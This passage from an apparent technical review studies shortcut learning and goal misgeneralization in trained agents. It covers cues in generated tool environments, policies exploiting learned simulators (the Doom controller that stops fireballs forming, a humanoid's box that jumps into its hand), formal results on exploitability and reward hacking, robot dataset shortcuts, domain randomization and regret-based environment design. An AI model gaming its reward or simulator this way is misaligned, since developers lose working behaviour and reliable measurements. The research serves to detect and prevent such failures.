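More environments can help even when most of them share a cue. Suppose the right record is the newest in 98% of environments. A random set of 10 has an 82% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case the agent gets no evidence against the cue. A set of 526 contains about ten exceptions on average. The share α is the same, but the agent now sees the cue fail sometimes, and in CoinRun a similar share of exceptions made a large difference.

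If the pipeline enforces the cue, however, generating more environments adds no exceptions. The acting user is number 1 in all 526 environments, and would still be number 1 in every environment if there were 526,000. Varying the subject matter doesn't help either, because the shop, the clinic and the film library all follow the same instructions.

Greater variety can even encourage shortcuts if it leaves too little practice with each tool. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) studies agents trained to imitate recorded runs. Agents trained in environments with few functions and many examples tended to cope better when the interface changed, while those from environments with many functions and little data were more likely to rely on superficial features of the interface. Agent World Model has about 35 tools and only ten tasks per environment, but its agents learn by trial and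 error and must look up the available tools at the start of every attempt, which should make memorising an interface less useful.

The benchmark gains also don't rule out that the agent relies on shared cues. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks but only 1.1 on the hardest. Much of the improvement could therefore come from calling tools correctly, which an agent can do whether it chose the record for a good reason or a bad one. A cue that misleads the agent in a few per cent of cases would barely lower an average that rose by 12 points.

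Because these environments are code, a direct test would take little work. A program could give the acting user a different number, move that user to the middle of the table and shuffle the dates, while leaving the requests unchanged and updating the checking code to match. Any drop in the agent's success rate would measure how much it had relied on those features. Wang and colleagues compare agents across benchmarks but don't run this test.

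## Doom and a humanoid robot: policies that exploit errors in a learned simulator

In Agent World Model, a stock count changes only when the program changes it. A learned world model predicts each change instead, and some of its predictions are wrong. An agent trained inside it may find an action that earns reward in the simulator but does nothing useful in reality, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

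### Doom without fireballs

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a well-known early case in the shooting game Doom. In this version, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay still. The player earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute according to the preprint, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Surviving an average of 750 steps, or about 20 seconds, counts as solving the game.

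The agent had three parts. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, trained on recordings of a player moving at random, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The third part, a small controller, chose the moves and was trained only in the second network's simulation of the game. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 variants of the controller at a time, running each one 16 times, and based new variants on the ones that survived longest.

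In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting in some runs. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. The simulator had no rule for when monsters fire. It predicted the next moment from an internal state, which the player's moves affected. The controller also received this state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

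They made such tricks harder by adding randomness. At each step, the simulator calculated the probabilities of several possible futures and drew one. A setting called temperature controlled the draw. At a low temperature, the simulator nearly always picked the most likely future, and raising the temperature made it pick unlikely ones more often. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between runs.

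| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent | – | 820 ± 58 |

The agent trained at temperature 0.10 survived almost the full minute in the simulator but did slightly worse than a random player in the game. At that temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulator never switched to the less likely future in which a fireball forms. Any policy would have scored nearly as well, so the high score didn't reflect a clever exploit, and the agent had no reason to learn to dodge.

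Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It probably also made precise tricks unreliable, since a movement that prevents a fireball after one random draw may not prevent it after the next, while dodging works after most draws. At a temperature of 1.15, simulated fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. It survived longer in the actual game, which was easier than the simulator. At 1.30, the simulator was so difficult that the agent learned less, although its results varied less from run to run.

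Scores in the simulator fell steadily as the temperature rose. Someone who chose the temperature by those scores would have picked 0.10, which did worst in the actual game. Only tests in the actual game showed that 1.15 was best.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and concludes that an agent in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". The Doom networks were tiny by current standards, with about 6 million parameters in total, but much larger simulators have quirks too.

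### A box that jumps into the hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their simulator, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted what the robot's camera would show after each command. They first trained it on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot handling objects without a fixed task. People labelled the frames that showed the desired behaviour, and a reward model learned to recognise them.

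The policy learned at least two exploits. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed well away from the box and drew it closer as if by an "invisible force".

Amigo and colleagues don't trace the cause, but if a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, the simulator could have learned to link the two, much as video models link keys and doors. Other robot simulators make similar mistakes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four publicly released models, which often predicted success for actions known to fail. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that "hallucinated success" was the most common error in simulators trained on other data, such as human demonstrations, which mostly show tasks going well.

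To correct the G1 simulator, Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the exploits did not work. They added recordings of these runs to the training data, fine-tuned the simulator on all the data collected so far, and repeated the process for seven rounds. Each round added between 0.19 and 1 hour of data, for a total of 4.4 hours. Their before-and-after pictures show that the box in the simulator no longer jumps into the hand or slides towards it.

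The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot, without further training on it. A policy that imitated human demonstrations managed 7 of 10, so the difference could easily be luck. A third policy, trained in the same simulator with the standard algorithm PPO, succeeded only once. The patched simulator was good enough to train a working policy but did not guarantee one. The patched and unpatched simulators are compared using pictures rather than success rates, so it is unclear how much the patching contributed to the 8 successes.

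Using a policy to search for errors has a clear advantage over looking through the simulated worlds. A simulator that draws whole rooms makes many small mistakes, and the policy finds the ones that increase its reward. People still had to label frames, run the robot, and explore the simulated room through a virtual-reality headset to find regions that the simulator handled badly.

### False mechanisms and predictive cues

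The jumping box is a generator artifact, an error that comes from how the world was generated and has no counterpart in reality. It is also a false mechanism, because in the simulator the lifting pose actually causes the box to rise and produces the reward.

An artifact can also be a predictive cue, which tends to appear where the reward is but does not cause it. Suppose a video model draws several boxes on a table and makes the one the robot should lift slightly sharper than the rest. Lifting the sharpest box earns the reward, but only because that box is the right one. If someone sharpened a different box instead, lifting that box would earn no reward.

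A false mechanism in a simulator normally leads to a failure to transfer. The exploiting G1 policy lifted the box in the simulator by a method that works only there. It did not need to learn to grasp, so it fails on the real robot. A predictive cue can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which the robot grasps well but lifts the wrong box. The two failures overlap somewhat, since one could describe a robot that raises an empty hand as pursuing the goal of raising its hand. Some artifacts could lead to either failure. Where objects vanish once they leave the view, as they can in Genie's worlds, an agent might learn to remove an obstacle by looking away from it, or it might learn to prefer objects it can see.

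The difference affects how developers can find and fix the problem. One attempt on a real robot shows that the lifting pose doesn't work, because the box stays on the table. A more accurate simulator also removes the exploit, but it does not remove a predictive cue. The CoinRun agents trained in the game itself, where every jump and collision followed the true rules, and they still learned to run to the right.

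There is much less evidence that learned simulators create predictive cues strong enough to mislead an agent. Ha and Schmidhuber, Amigo and colleagues, and *PlayWorld* all describe policies that exploited false predictions, but none reports moving a harmless visual artifact to test whether the policy would follow it.

### When exploitation is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, with later rewards counting for less. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

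J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

This definition covers predictive cues as well as false mechanisms. In the blue lamp example, the lamp-seeker outscores an exit-seeker that occasionally gets stuck, but the lamp-seeker would do far worse in real buildings if the lamp usually hung elsewhere. Scores in the training worlds put the two policies in the wrong order, even though nothing in those worlds breaks the laws of physics.

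The paper's main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable whenever the available policies include some policy together with every slight variation of it. The exceptions are when all the policies rank in the same order in the simulator and in reality, or when every policy gets the same score in one of them. Exploitation remains unavoidable even if the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given situation.

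The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the direction of change that raises the real score fastest with the direction that raises the simulated score fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one score and lowers the other, so the simulator misranks the policies before and after that change. If the directions match throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the scores implies that they match everywhere, and the two scores then rank policies identically.

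The theorem does not determine how large the error is or whether training will find it. Two policies might differ by a thousandth of a point in each world, which nobody would notice.

Reward hacking has a parallel definition, with an imperfect reward function in place of the imperfect simulator. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved that reward hacking is avoidable when there are only finitely many policies. Apart from degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking, though it may score two policies as equal when one is better. Their proof changes the reward gradually until the first tie appears. This works because a policy's score is a weighted sum of rewards, which can be any numbers. The proof doesn't directly carry over to simulators, because a simulator consists of probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the score depends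 on them in a more complicated way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the guarantee does not carry over to finite sets of policies in general. Of the three policies in the example, one earns the reward in every situation, one in none, and one in only some. Every possible simulator ranks the three correctly, so none differs from the true ranking in a harmless way. Exploitation is also impossible in this example, so it does not show that any particular finite set is vulnerable.

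### Two policies on a ledge

The same paper proves that a simulator is safe over short enough periods, and its proof uses an example with two policies. Suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 point for every step it stays up, and at each step it leans left or right. In reality, leaning left is safe and leaning right carries a 1% risk of a fall, after which it earns nothing more. The simulator has left and right swapped.

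The simulator's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, yet the policy that eventually falls scores higher in it. How much reward this error loses depends on how far ahead rewards matter. If each step's reward counts for γ times the one before, the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is 1/(1 − γ). With an effective horizon of 10, the true value of always leaning left is 10 points and that of always leaning right is about 9.2. With a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50.

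The safe horizon is the longest effective horizon at which the simulator can't get a pair of policies badly wrong. Here "badly" means that the two policies differ by more than ε points in reality, and by more than ε points the other way in the simulator. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for any situation and action (formally, the total variation distance). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the safe horizon is

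H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For the ledge, H is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and the tolerance is 1 point. Extending H to 101 steps would require a simulator a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001. Doom requires a far more accurate simulator because its runs last up to 2,100 steps. If that limit is the effective horizon and the tolerated error is 100 steps, the formula requires a δ of about 1 in 42,000.

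This is a worst-case bound, and most simulators will do better. It is also hard to apply because δ covers every possible situation, including those nobody has recorded. But it explains why a simulator can look accurate from one moment to the next and still be poor for training.

### Making exploits less profitable

One remedy is to penalise the agent for entering situations where the simulator is unreliable. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, did this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their simulator contained an ensemble, a set of five networks that each predicted what would happen next. The more the five disagreed, the more reward the agent lost:

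adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

Disagreement tracked the simulator's actual error, so it was a reasonable warning sign. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies scored well in the simulator, but in tests outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, policies became too cautious. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, rebuilt the method and found that the penalty narrowed the gap between rewards in the learned model and in a conventional physics simulator. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot policies, penalising simulated action sequences where the predictions have gone badly wrong.

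A penalty like this fails when the networks agree on the same mistake. Amigo and colleagues used a second, smaller world model alongside the main one, and it was overconfident, with the spread of its predictions only about 28% as large as their error. A predictive cue would not trigger the penalty at all. If the target box is sharper than the others in every recording, all five networks will agree, correctly, that it stays sharper.

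Shorter simulated runs give errors less time to build up, as the safe horizon implies. But the G1 policies still learned their exploits in runs of only 64 steps, about six seconds, that started from real recorded frames, because a simulated box can jump into a hand in a single step. Runs can also be too short for the task, as they were for the shield-collecting agent.

The clearest measurements of short runs come from training the simulator, not the policy. Zymla and colleagues trained an ANYmal D simulator on runs that stopped when its ensemble's predictions diverged too much, which cut the number of predicted steps in training by 72%. Its error over 160 steps was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for a simulator always trained on 32-step runs. A simulator trained mostly on 8-step runs had the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160, at 0.458, so training on short runs can hide errors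 that appear in longer ones.

Xu and colleagues used examples of failure to reduce the false predictions. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by making the robot let go too early, carried out the altered actions to see what happened, and fine-tuned released simulators on the results. On one set of tasks, the share of known failures that a simulator scored as likely successes fell from 80% to an average of 38% over four training runs. In one of those runs, however, the share of successes wrongly scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Robots controlled by the repaired model did no better at their tasks, but they already succeeded more than 96% of the time.

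Altered demonstrations also taught the simulator to separate success from failure much better than the same number of failures from a policy's own attempts. Amigo and colleagues patched the G1 simulator with data from policies' own attempts, so their method may not have been the most efficient. But those policies had targeted the simulator's errors, so their failures may have been more informative than ordinary ones.

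The remaining check is performance in the real world. *PlayWorld* used a simulator trained on 30 hours of a robot's unsupervised play, which included many failures. It tested 18 policies, each in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.88, so the simulator was good at ranking policies that had trained elsewhere. Training a policy inside the simulator is riskier because training searches for high scores, including false ones. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. The distinction also fits the theorem, which applies to the continuous range of policies that training explores but not to a fixed list of 18.

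In *PlayWorld*'s experiments, some policies that had learned nonsensical tricks in weaker simulators still worked well on the real robot, perhaps because the situations that triggered the tricks never occurred there. Longer training did more harm, as scores in the simulator kept rising while success on the real robot fell. The paper recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training.

With twenty trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only large changes are detectable. Real trials also test only the scenes that someone sets up. If there is just one box on the table, a policy that reaches for the sharpest box will pass every time.

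## Robot policies: randomizing the features that designers think of

Predictive cues like the sharper box can also arise in real data. Many robot policies learn from recordings pooled from different laboratories, each with its own tables, cameras and tasks. A policy trained on these recordings can often infer the task from how the room looks and ignore the instruction.

These policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Most learn by copying demonstrations rather than from reward, but correct demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity as a correct reward.

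### Tasks that come with their own background

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recordings. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its sub-datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

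The sub-datasets have little in common, and only 165 of 182,158 tasks appear in more than one. Links between background and task can also form within a single laboratory. In one Berkeley sub-dataset, people moving around changed the background at about the same times as the task changed. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that a slightly shifted camera can be enough to identify a task.

To measure this structure, Xing and colleagues used pretrained vision networks to convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers. They defined the diversity of a sub-dataset as

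diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × d²)

where d is the distance between two images from that sub-dataset, and t controls how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images were identical, diversity would be 1. If every pair were 0.5 apart and t were 20, it would be about 148. Disparity uses the same formula, but with the two images taken from different sub-datasets.

Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than common image datasets. The robot sub-datasets were also further apart than the image datasets when t was high and only close matches counted. They were closer together when t was low, because nearly all of them show indoor tabletops.

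Xing and colleagues then considered two laboratories that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. They assumed that task and viewpoint are independent within each laboratory, and measured the link between them in the pooled data on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other). They proved that this link, the normalized mutual information, equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints in both laboratories, in bits. Two equally common options count as 1 bit and four as 2 bits. If each laboratory films one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, C is 8 and the link is about 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals the laboratory with certainty, though. The link is weaker only because the laboratory no longer settles which task to do.

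The paper also gives an upper bound on the link. The bound is zero when the laboratories share all their tasks and viewpoints, but it can fail if they use them in different proportions, because a few shared examples do not remove a correlation. Suppose one laboratory uses the left camera in 99% of its recordings and, independently, does task A in 99%. The other uses the right camera in 99% and, independently, does task B in 99%. Both laboratories have both tasks and both viewpoints, so the bound is zero, but 98% of the pooled recordings from the left camera show task A.

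### Breaking the link on purpose

The researchers tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. They paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles and another set with a different range, then swapped the pairings in the test. All three policies went from failing completely to succeeding some of the time when the researchers widened the range of angles within each set or brought the two ranges closer together.

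More variety did not always help. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate fell to zero. A diversity score would have risen, even though the viewpoint now perfectly identified the task.

They also trained π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real arm. They used 20 demonstrations of moving one bag, recorded from the left camera, and 20 of moving another bag, recorded from the right camera. Both bags were on the table throughout. They then swapped the cameras and had people score each attempt from 0 (no sign of the shortcut) to 1 (the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in training).

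| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0.00 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked even though the first two were never filmed from the opposite cameras. Training on one task from both viewpoints was apparently enough to teach the policy that the viewpoint does not determine the task. Each condition had only ten trials, but the improvement is large.

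In another experiment, the camera and a yellow tablecloth both indicated whether to move a banana or a watermelon. The researchers used software to swap the fruit between the images, which cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25.

In each of these experiments, the researchers had created the correlation, so they knew what to vary. Xing and colleagues say they did not identify the specific correlations that policies exploit in Open X-Embodiment, and they call for tools to do so automatically.

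### Domain randomization

In a simulator, a designer can vary features without filming anything again. Domain randomization starts with a list of features that should not matter, such as wall colour and lighting, and a range for each. The program draws new values for every training world, and the agent learns to do well on average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, writes the aim as

maximize over θ: E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

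where ξ is one set of drawn values, p is the distribution that the designer chose, and J is the average total reward of the policy π_θ in that world.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomization to train networks to locate simple shapes on a table. They randomized the textures, lights, camera, object positions and number of other objects, and did not aim for realism. The networks were trained without any real photographs of the task, and some had no earlier training on real images. Their average error on real photographs was about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

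OpenAI then applied the method to physical properties. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a robot hand that turned a block to requested positions. When trained with randomized friction, sizes and other properties, it managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with 0 without randomization. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated part of the design in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their program widened a feature's range once the policy performed well enough on the current range, but it did not add features to the designers' list.

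The method is still widely used, including as a baseline for methods that choose worlds by regret. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors. Without visual randomization, it succeeded on 5% to 20% of attempts, depending on the type of door. With random textures on every surface and 5,233 lighting backdrops, it succeeded on 81% to 86%. On real doors, the finished policy succeeded 83% of the time, about as often as an expert operating the robot by remote control.

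### What randomization guarantees

If a program draws a feature independently of everything else in the world, the feature carries no information about the goal. Writing e for the feature and G for the goal's location,

P(G | e) = P(G)

so knowing e does not help an agent find G. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes the same argument for networks that learn from labelled images. If the correct label is independent of the feature, training encourages the network to ignore the feature.

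The guarantee covers only features on the list. Suppose the exit of a building is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In 98% of the buildings, the walls are red if the exit is on the left and green if it is on the right. In 98%, a lamp hangs on the same side as the exit. The table gives the share of buildings in which each rule leads to the exit.

| Randomized features | Choose a side by wall colour | Go to the lamp | Go to the exit |
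|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Wall colour | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Wall colour and lamp position | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A designer who randomizes wall colour but overlooks the lamp gets the result in the second row. Drawing the wall colour from a million shades instead of two would not change that result. Randomizing only the walls could even make the lamp more of a problem, because an agent that would otherwise have relied on wall colour now has only the lamp as a shortcut.

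The designer also has to draw the features separately for each world. Picking a random background for each task and keeping it creates a correlation between background and task, as the experiment with ten viewpoints showed. The guarantee holds only on average over many draws, so a small sample can still contain chance correlations. Tobin and colleagues found that their networks did much worse with fewer than 1,000 textures.

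### The feature nobody listed

Designers choose which features to randomize based on experience, guesswork and what their simulator can change. Xue and colleagues say they randomized "all conceivable aspects" of the doors' physical properties, but such a list can't include features the designers didn't think of. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that finding useful ranges for the listed features often takes careful tuning and substantial human effort.

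Researchers disagree on which features matter most. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomized background, lighting, objects on the table, table height and camera position. Randomizing all five worked best, but table height and camera position, which change the geometry of the scene, mattered more than the others. In *VLK* (2026), which trained a humanoid robot to walk to places, lighting mattered far more than the camera. The success rate was 41% without randomization, 48% with only the camera randomized, 87% with only the lighting, and 90% with both.

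The *VLK* test varied the lighting and the camera. Such a test shows whether randomizing those features worked, but it provides little evidence about features that were not varied in either training or testing. CoinRun had the same gap because its generator, a form of domain randomization, did not vary the coin's position.

Tobin and colleagues trained one network on scenes that omitted every object except the target, a cone. When the cone was alone in a real photograph, the network's average error was 1.5 centimetres, nearly as low as with the full method. When other objects were present, the error rose to 7.2 centimetres, compared with 1.8 for a network trained with clutter. This was probably because "find the object" had been a perfect proxy for "find the cone" during training.

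Designers can also work backwards from failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically. In its demonstrations, white backgrounds usually appeared with horizontal pulls, so it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations responsible. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the success rate rose from 44% to 84%. Designers don't have to list features in advance to use this approach, but they do need trials in which the correlation no longer holds and someone has noticed the failure.

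### Repainting recorded scenes

A generative model might vary features that no designer would list. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) changes the appearance of recorded robot demonstrations. A vision-language model describes the scene and edits one attribute in the description, such as the colour of an object or the background. A video model then redraws the recording from the new description, guided by the outlines in each original frame. The robot's movements stay the same, and the language model rewrites the instruction if necessary, for instance from "black bowl" to "red metal bowl".

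On the LIBERO benchmark, a policy trained on an equal mixture of recorded and repainted demonstrations succeeded 96.5% of the time, about as often as one trained only on recordings (96.9%). On a version of the benchmark with altered scenes, the mixture raised success from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for changed camera viewpoints, although nobody had edited the viewpoint in the training demonstrations. Kim, Choi and colleagues attribute this to the video model receiving only outlines and a caption, so that it changes the appearance of the whole scene, including things the caption doesn't mention.

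This is evidence that repainting can widen the list of randomized features, but the coverage was uneven. Robustness to lighting did not improve, although lighting was often mentioned in the edits.

The outlines also preserve the layout. If the target is always on the left in the recordings, it will be on the left in every repainted copy. A repainted CoinRun would have new colours and materials, but the coin would still be at the far right. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found robot policies that used this kind of cue, reaching for a prominent position, such as the top of the scene, whatever object the instruction named.

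In the real-robot experiments, the researchers chose which colours to repaint. One robot was trained on 100 demonstrations with black objects and seven recoloured copies of each demonstration. It succeeded in 47.5% of trials with objects in new colours, compared with none of 40 trials when it was trained without the copies. Another was trained on 43 demonstrations of picking up a red cube and one copy of each with the cube repainted blue. When both cubes were on the table and the instruction named the blue one, adding the copies raised the number of successes from 0 to 9 out of 21 trials.

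In that second experiment, every recorded scene had a red cube and every repainted scene had a blue one. Any trace the video model left in its pictures, such as a slight blur, therefore perfectly predicted the word "blue". The policy's nine successes in real scenes show that it did not depend entirely on such a trace, but the experiment cannot show whether the trace contributed to the 12 failures.

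The editing model can add correlations too. If it usually makes red bowls metal, as in the example above, colour and material will vary together in the new data. It also rewrites the instruction from the caption rather than the finished video, so a bowl that stays black can be labelled "red".

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that artifacts and implausible motion in repainted video can introduce new spurious correlations. They still got large benefits from repainted data. One policy's success rate at picking up a toy against new backgrounds rose from 5% to 85%, measured over 20 trials. In a separate test of predicted movements, their robustness score was 56 with equal amounts of repainted and real data, 60 with twice as much repainted as real, 37 with three times as much, 54 with four and 42 with five. The dip at three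 may be partly chance, but adding more repainted data clearly did not improve the score steadily.

*Physical AI* describes a study of robots trained on simulated and real data together, in which the best policies could tell the two sources apart. Such a policy could in principle learn to ignore wall colour in repainted scenes while still relying on it in recorded ones. Tong and colleagues' results on new backgrounds suggest that this did not happen much in their case.

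Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle to augmentation. Xing and colleagues had not tried augmentation on the whole of Open X-Embodiment, partly because of the computing it would take. *Augmentron* (2026) repaints recordings from four cameras in slightly less time than the recordings last, while an earlier system took about 16 times their length. By design, it leaves the robot and the task objects unchanged, so a spurious cue on the target object would remain.

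### Listing what matters instead

A designer can also list the few things that matter and change everything else. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What to Ignore, What to React* while training robot policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They kept the robot, the target object and the plate it belonged on, replaced the rest of the picture with the background of another scene, and penalized the policy if its choice of action changed. They also made pictures in which the target had moved, and rewarded the policy for responding differently to them.

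Average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 77.9% to 87.0% for one policy and from 46.3% to 62.9% for another. Under new lighting, which the altered pictures did not deliberately vary, the second policy's success rose from 28.5% to 51.7%.

In the building example, a designer using this method would mark the exit, and the lamp would disappear with the rest of the background even if the designer never thought of it. But the method needs an accurate outline of the target in every picture. Peng and colleagues took theirs from the simulator, which records where each object is. In a learned world model, another network would have to find the exit, and it might itself rely on lamps. Cues inside the outline would also remain, including the sharpness of the right box.

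### What randomization costs

Randomizing more features makes a task harder to learn. OpenAI's hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block without randomization, and about 100 years to reach the same level with full randomization. On the company's computers, training took 50 hours instead of 1.5. The resulting policy can also be too careful. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomization made a driving policy more robust but limited its performance, because it had to allow for conditions it would rarely meet.

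Randomization can also remove information that the agent should use. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture, so their networks could recognise a cone only by its shape and size. This is useful if cones come in all colours, but it would be a mistake for a robot that has to fetch the red cone. *ReShoot* keeps colour meaningful by rewriting instructions to match the new colours, but the policy got worse at following differently worded instructions. Kim, Choi and colleagues blame the rewriting for this.

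A cue that is sometimes misleading can still be worth keeping. If a designer puts every exit sign on a random wall during training, the agent learns to ignore the signs. This protects it in buildings where the signs are misleading, but in an ordinary building it would have to search for the way out instead of following the signs.

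## Cheese in a maze: choosing training worlds by regret

Randomization can't protect an agent from a correlation that no designer thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy in which an automatic adversary searches for worlds where the agent does much worse than it could, and the agent trains on those. An agent that has learned to seek the blue lamp does badly wherever the lamp hangs away from the exit, so the adversary should find those buildings even if nobody has noticed that the lamp and exit usually appear together.

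This approach is a form of unsupervised environment design (UED), which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020. Researchers had promoted UED as a way to train agents faster and make their skills more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether it also prevents goal misgeneralization. They proved that it does under ideal conditions, then measured how close existing methods come to this ideal.

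### Regret and distinguishing worlds

Let V(π; θ) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in a world θ. The policy's expected regret there, its shortfall from the best possible policy, is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The regret for a mixture of worlds is the average over the mixture.

Regret separates impossible worlds from worlds that the agent handles badly. If a maze has no route to the goal, every policy earns zero reward there, so every policy has zero regret. An adversary that chose worlds for low reward would favor such mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of the mazes it started from. The agents didn't become competent even in ordinary mazes.

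Formally, a world is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than C. The definition requires only one such policy because some policies that are optimal for the proxy goal lose little intended reward. For example, an agent can reach the lamp as fast as possible and then walk on to the exit.

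A share α of the training worlds and a larger share β of the deployment worlds are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing.

### Training on average reward can't rule out the proxy

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow it to fall short by a margin ε. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of worlds. With rewards between 0 and 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

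- comes within ε of the best average reward in training,
- pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and
- falls short of the best intended reward in deployment by more than β × C.

The proof constructs the policy so that it does what is best for the proxy in every world, and does so in distinguishing worlds in a way that makes its loss more than C. As with the blue lamp, its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, its loss is more than C in a share β of the worlds.

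In the blue lamp example, α is 0.005, so the theorem applies to any training process that may fall short by half a percentage point or more. The theorem shows that training could produce the lamp-seeker, but not how likely that is.

### Training on the worst regret can

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, judges a policy by its regret in the mixture of worlds that is worst for it. Training looks for the policy with the smallest such regret:

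min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any mixture the adversary could choose. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best intended reward in deployment, whatever α and β are, as long as the adversary could have chosen the deployment worlds.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its world. Some policy is then optimal in every world, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each world, so its average regret across worlds is also at most ε.

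The two rules can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Ordinary training favors the lamp-seeker over an exit-seeker that has a 1% chance of getting stuck in any building. Minimax regret ranks the exit-seeker higher because its regret is 0.01 whichever buildings are chosen, while an adversary can raise the lamp-seeker's regret to 1 by choosing only the five buildings where the lamp hangs elsewhere.

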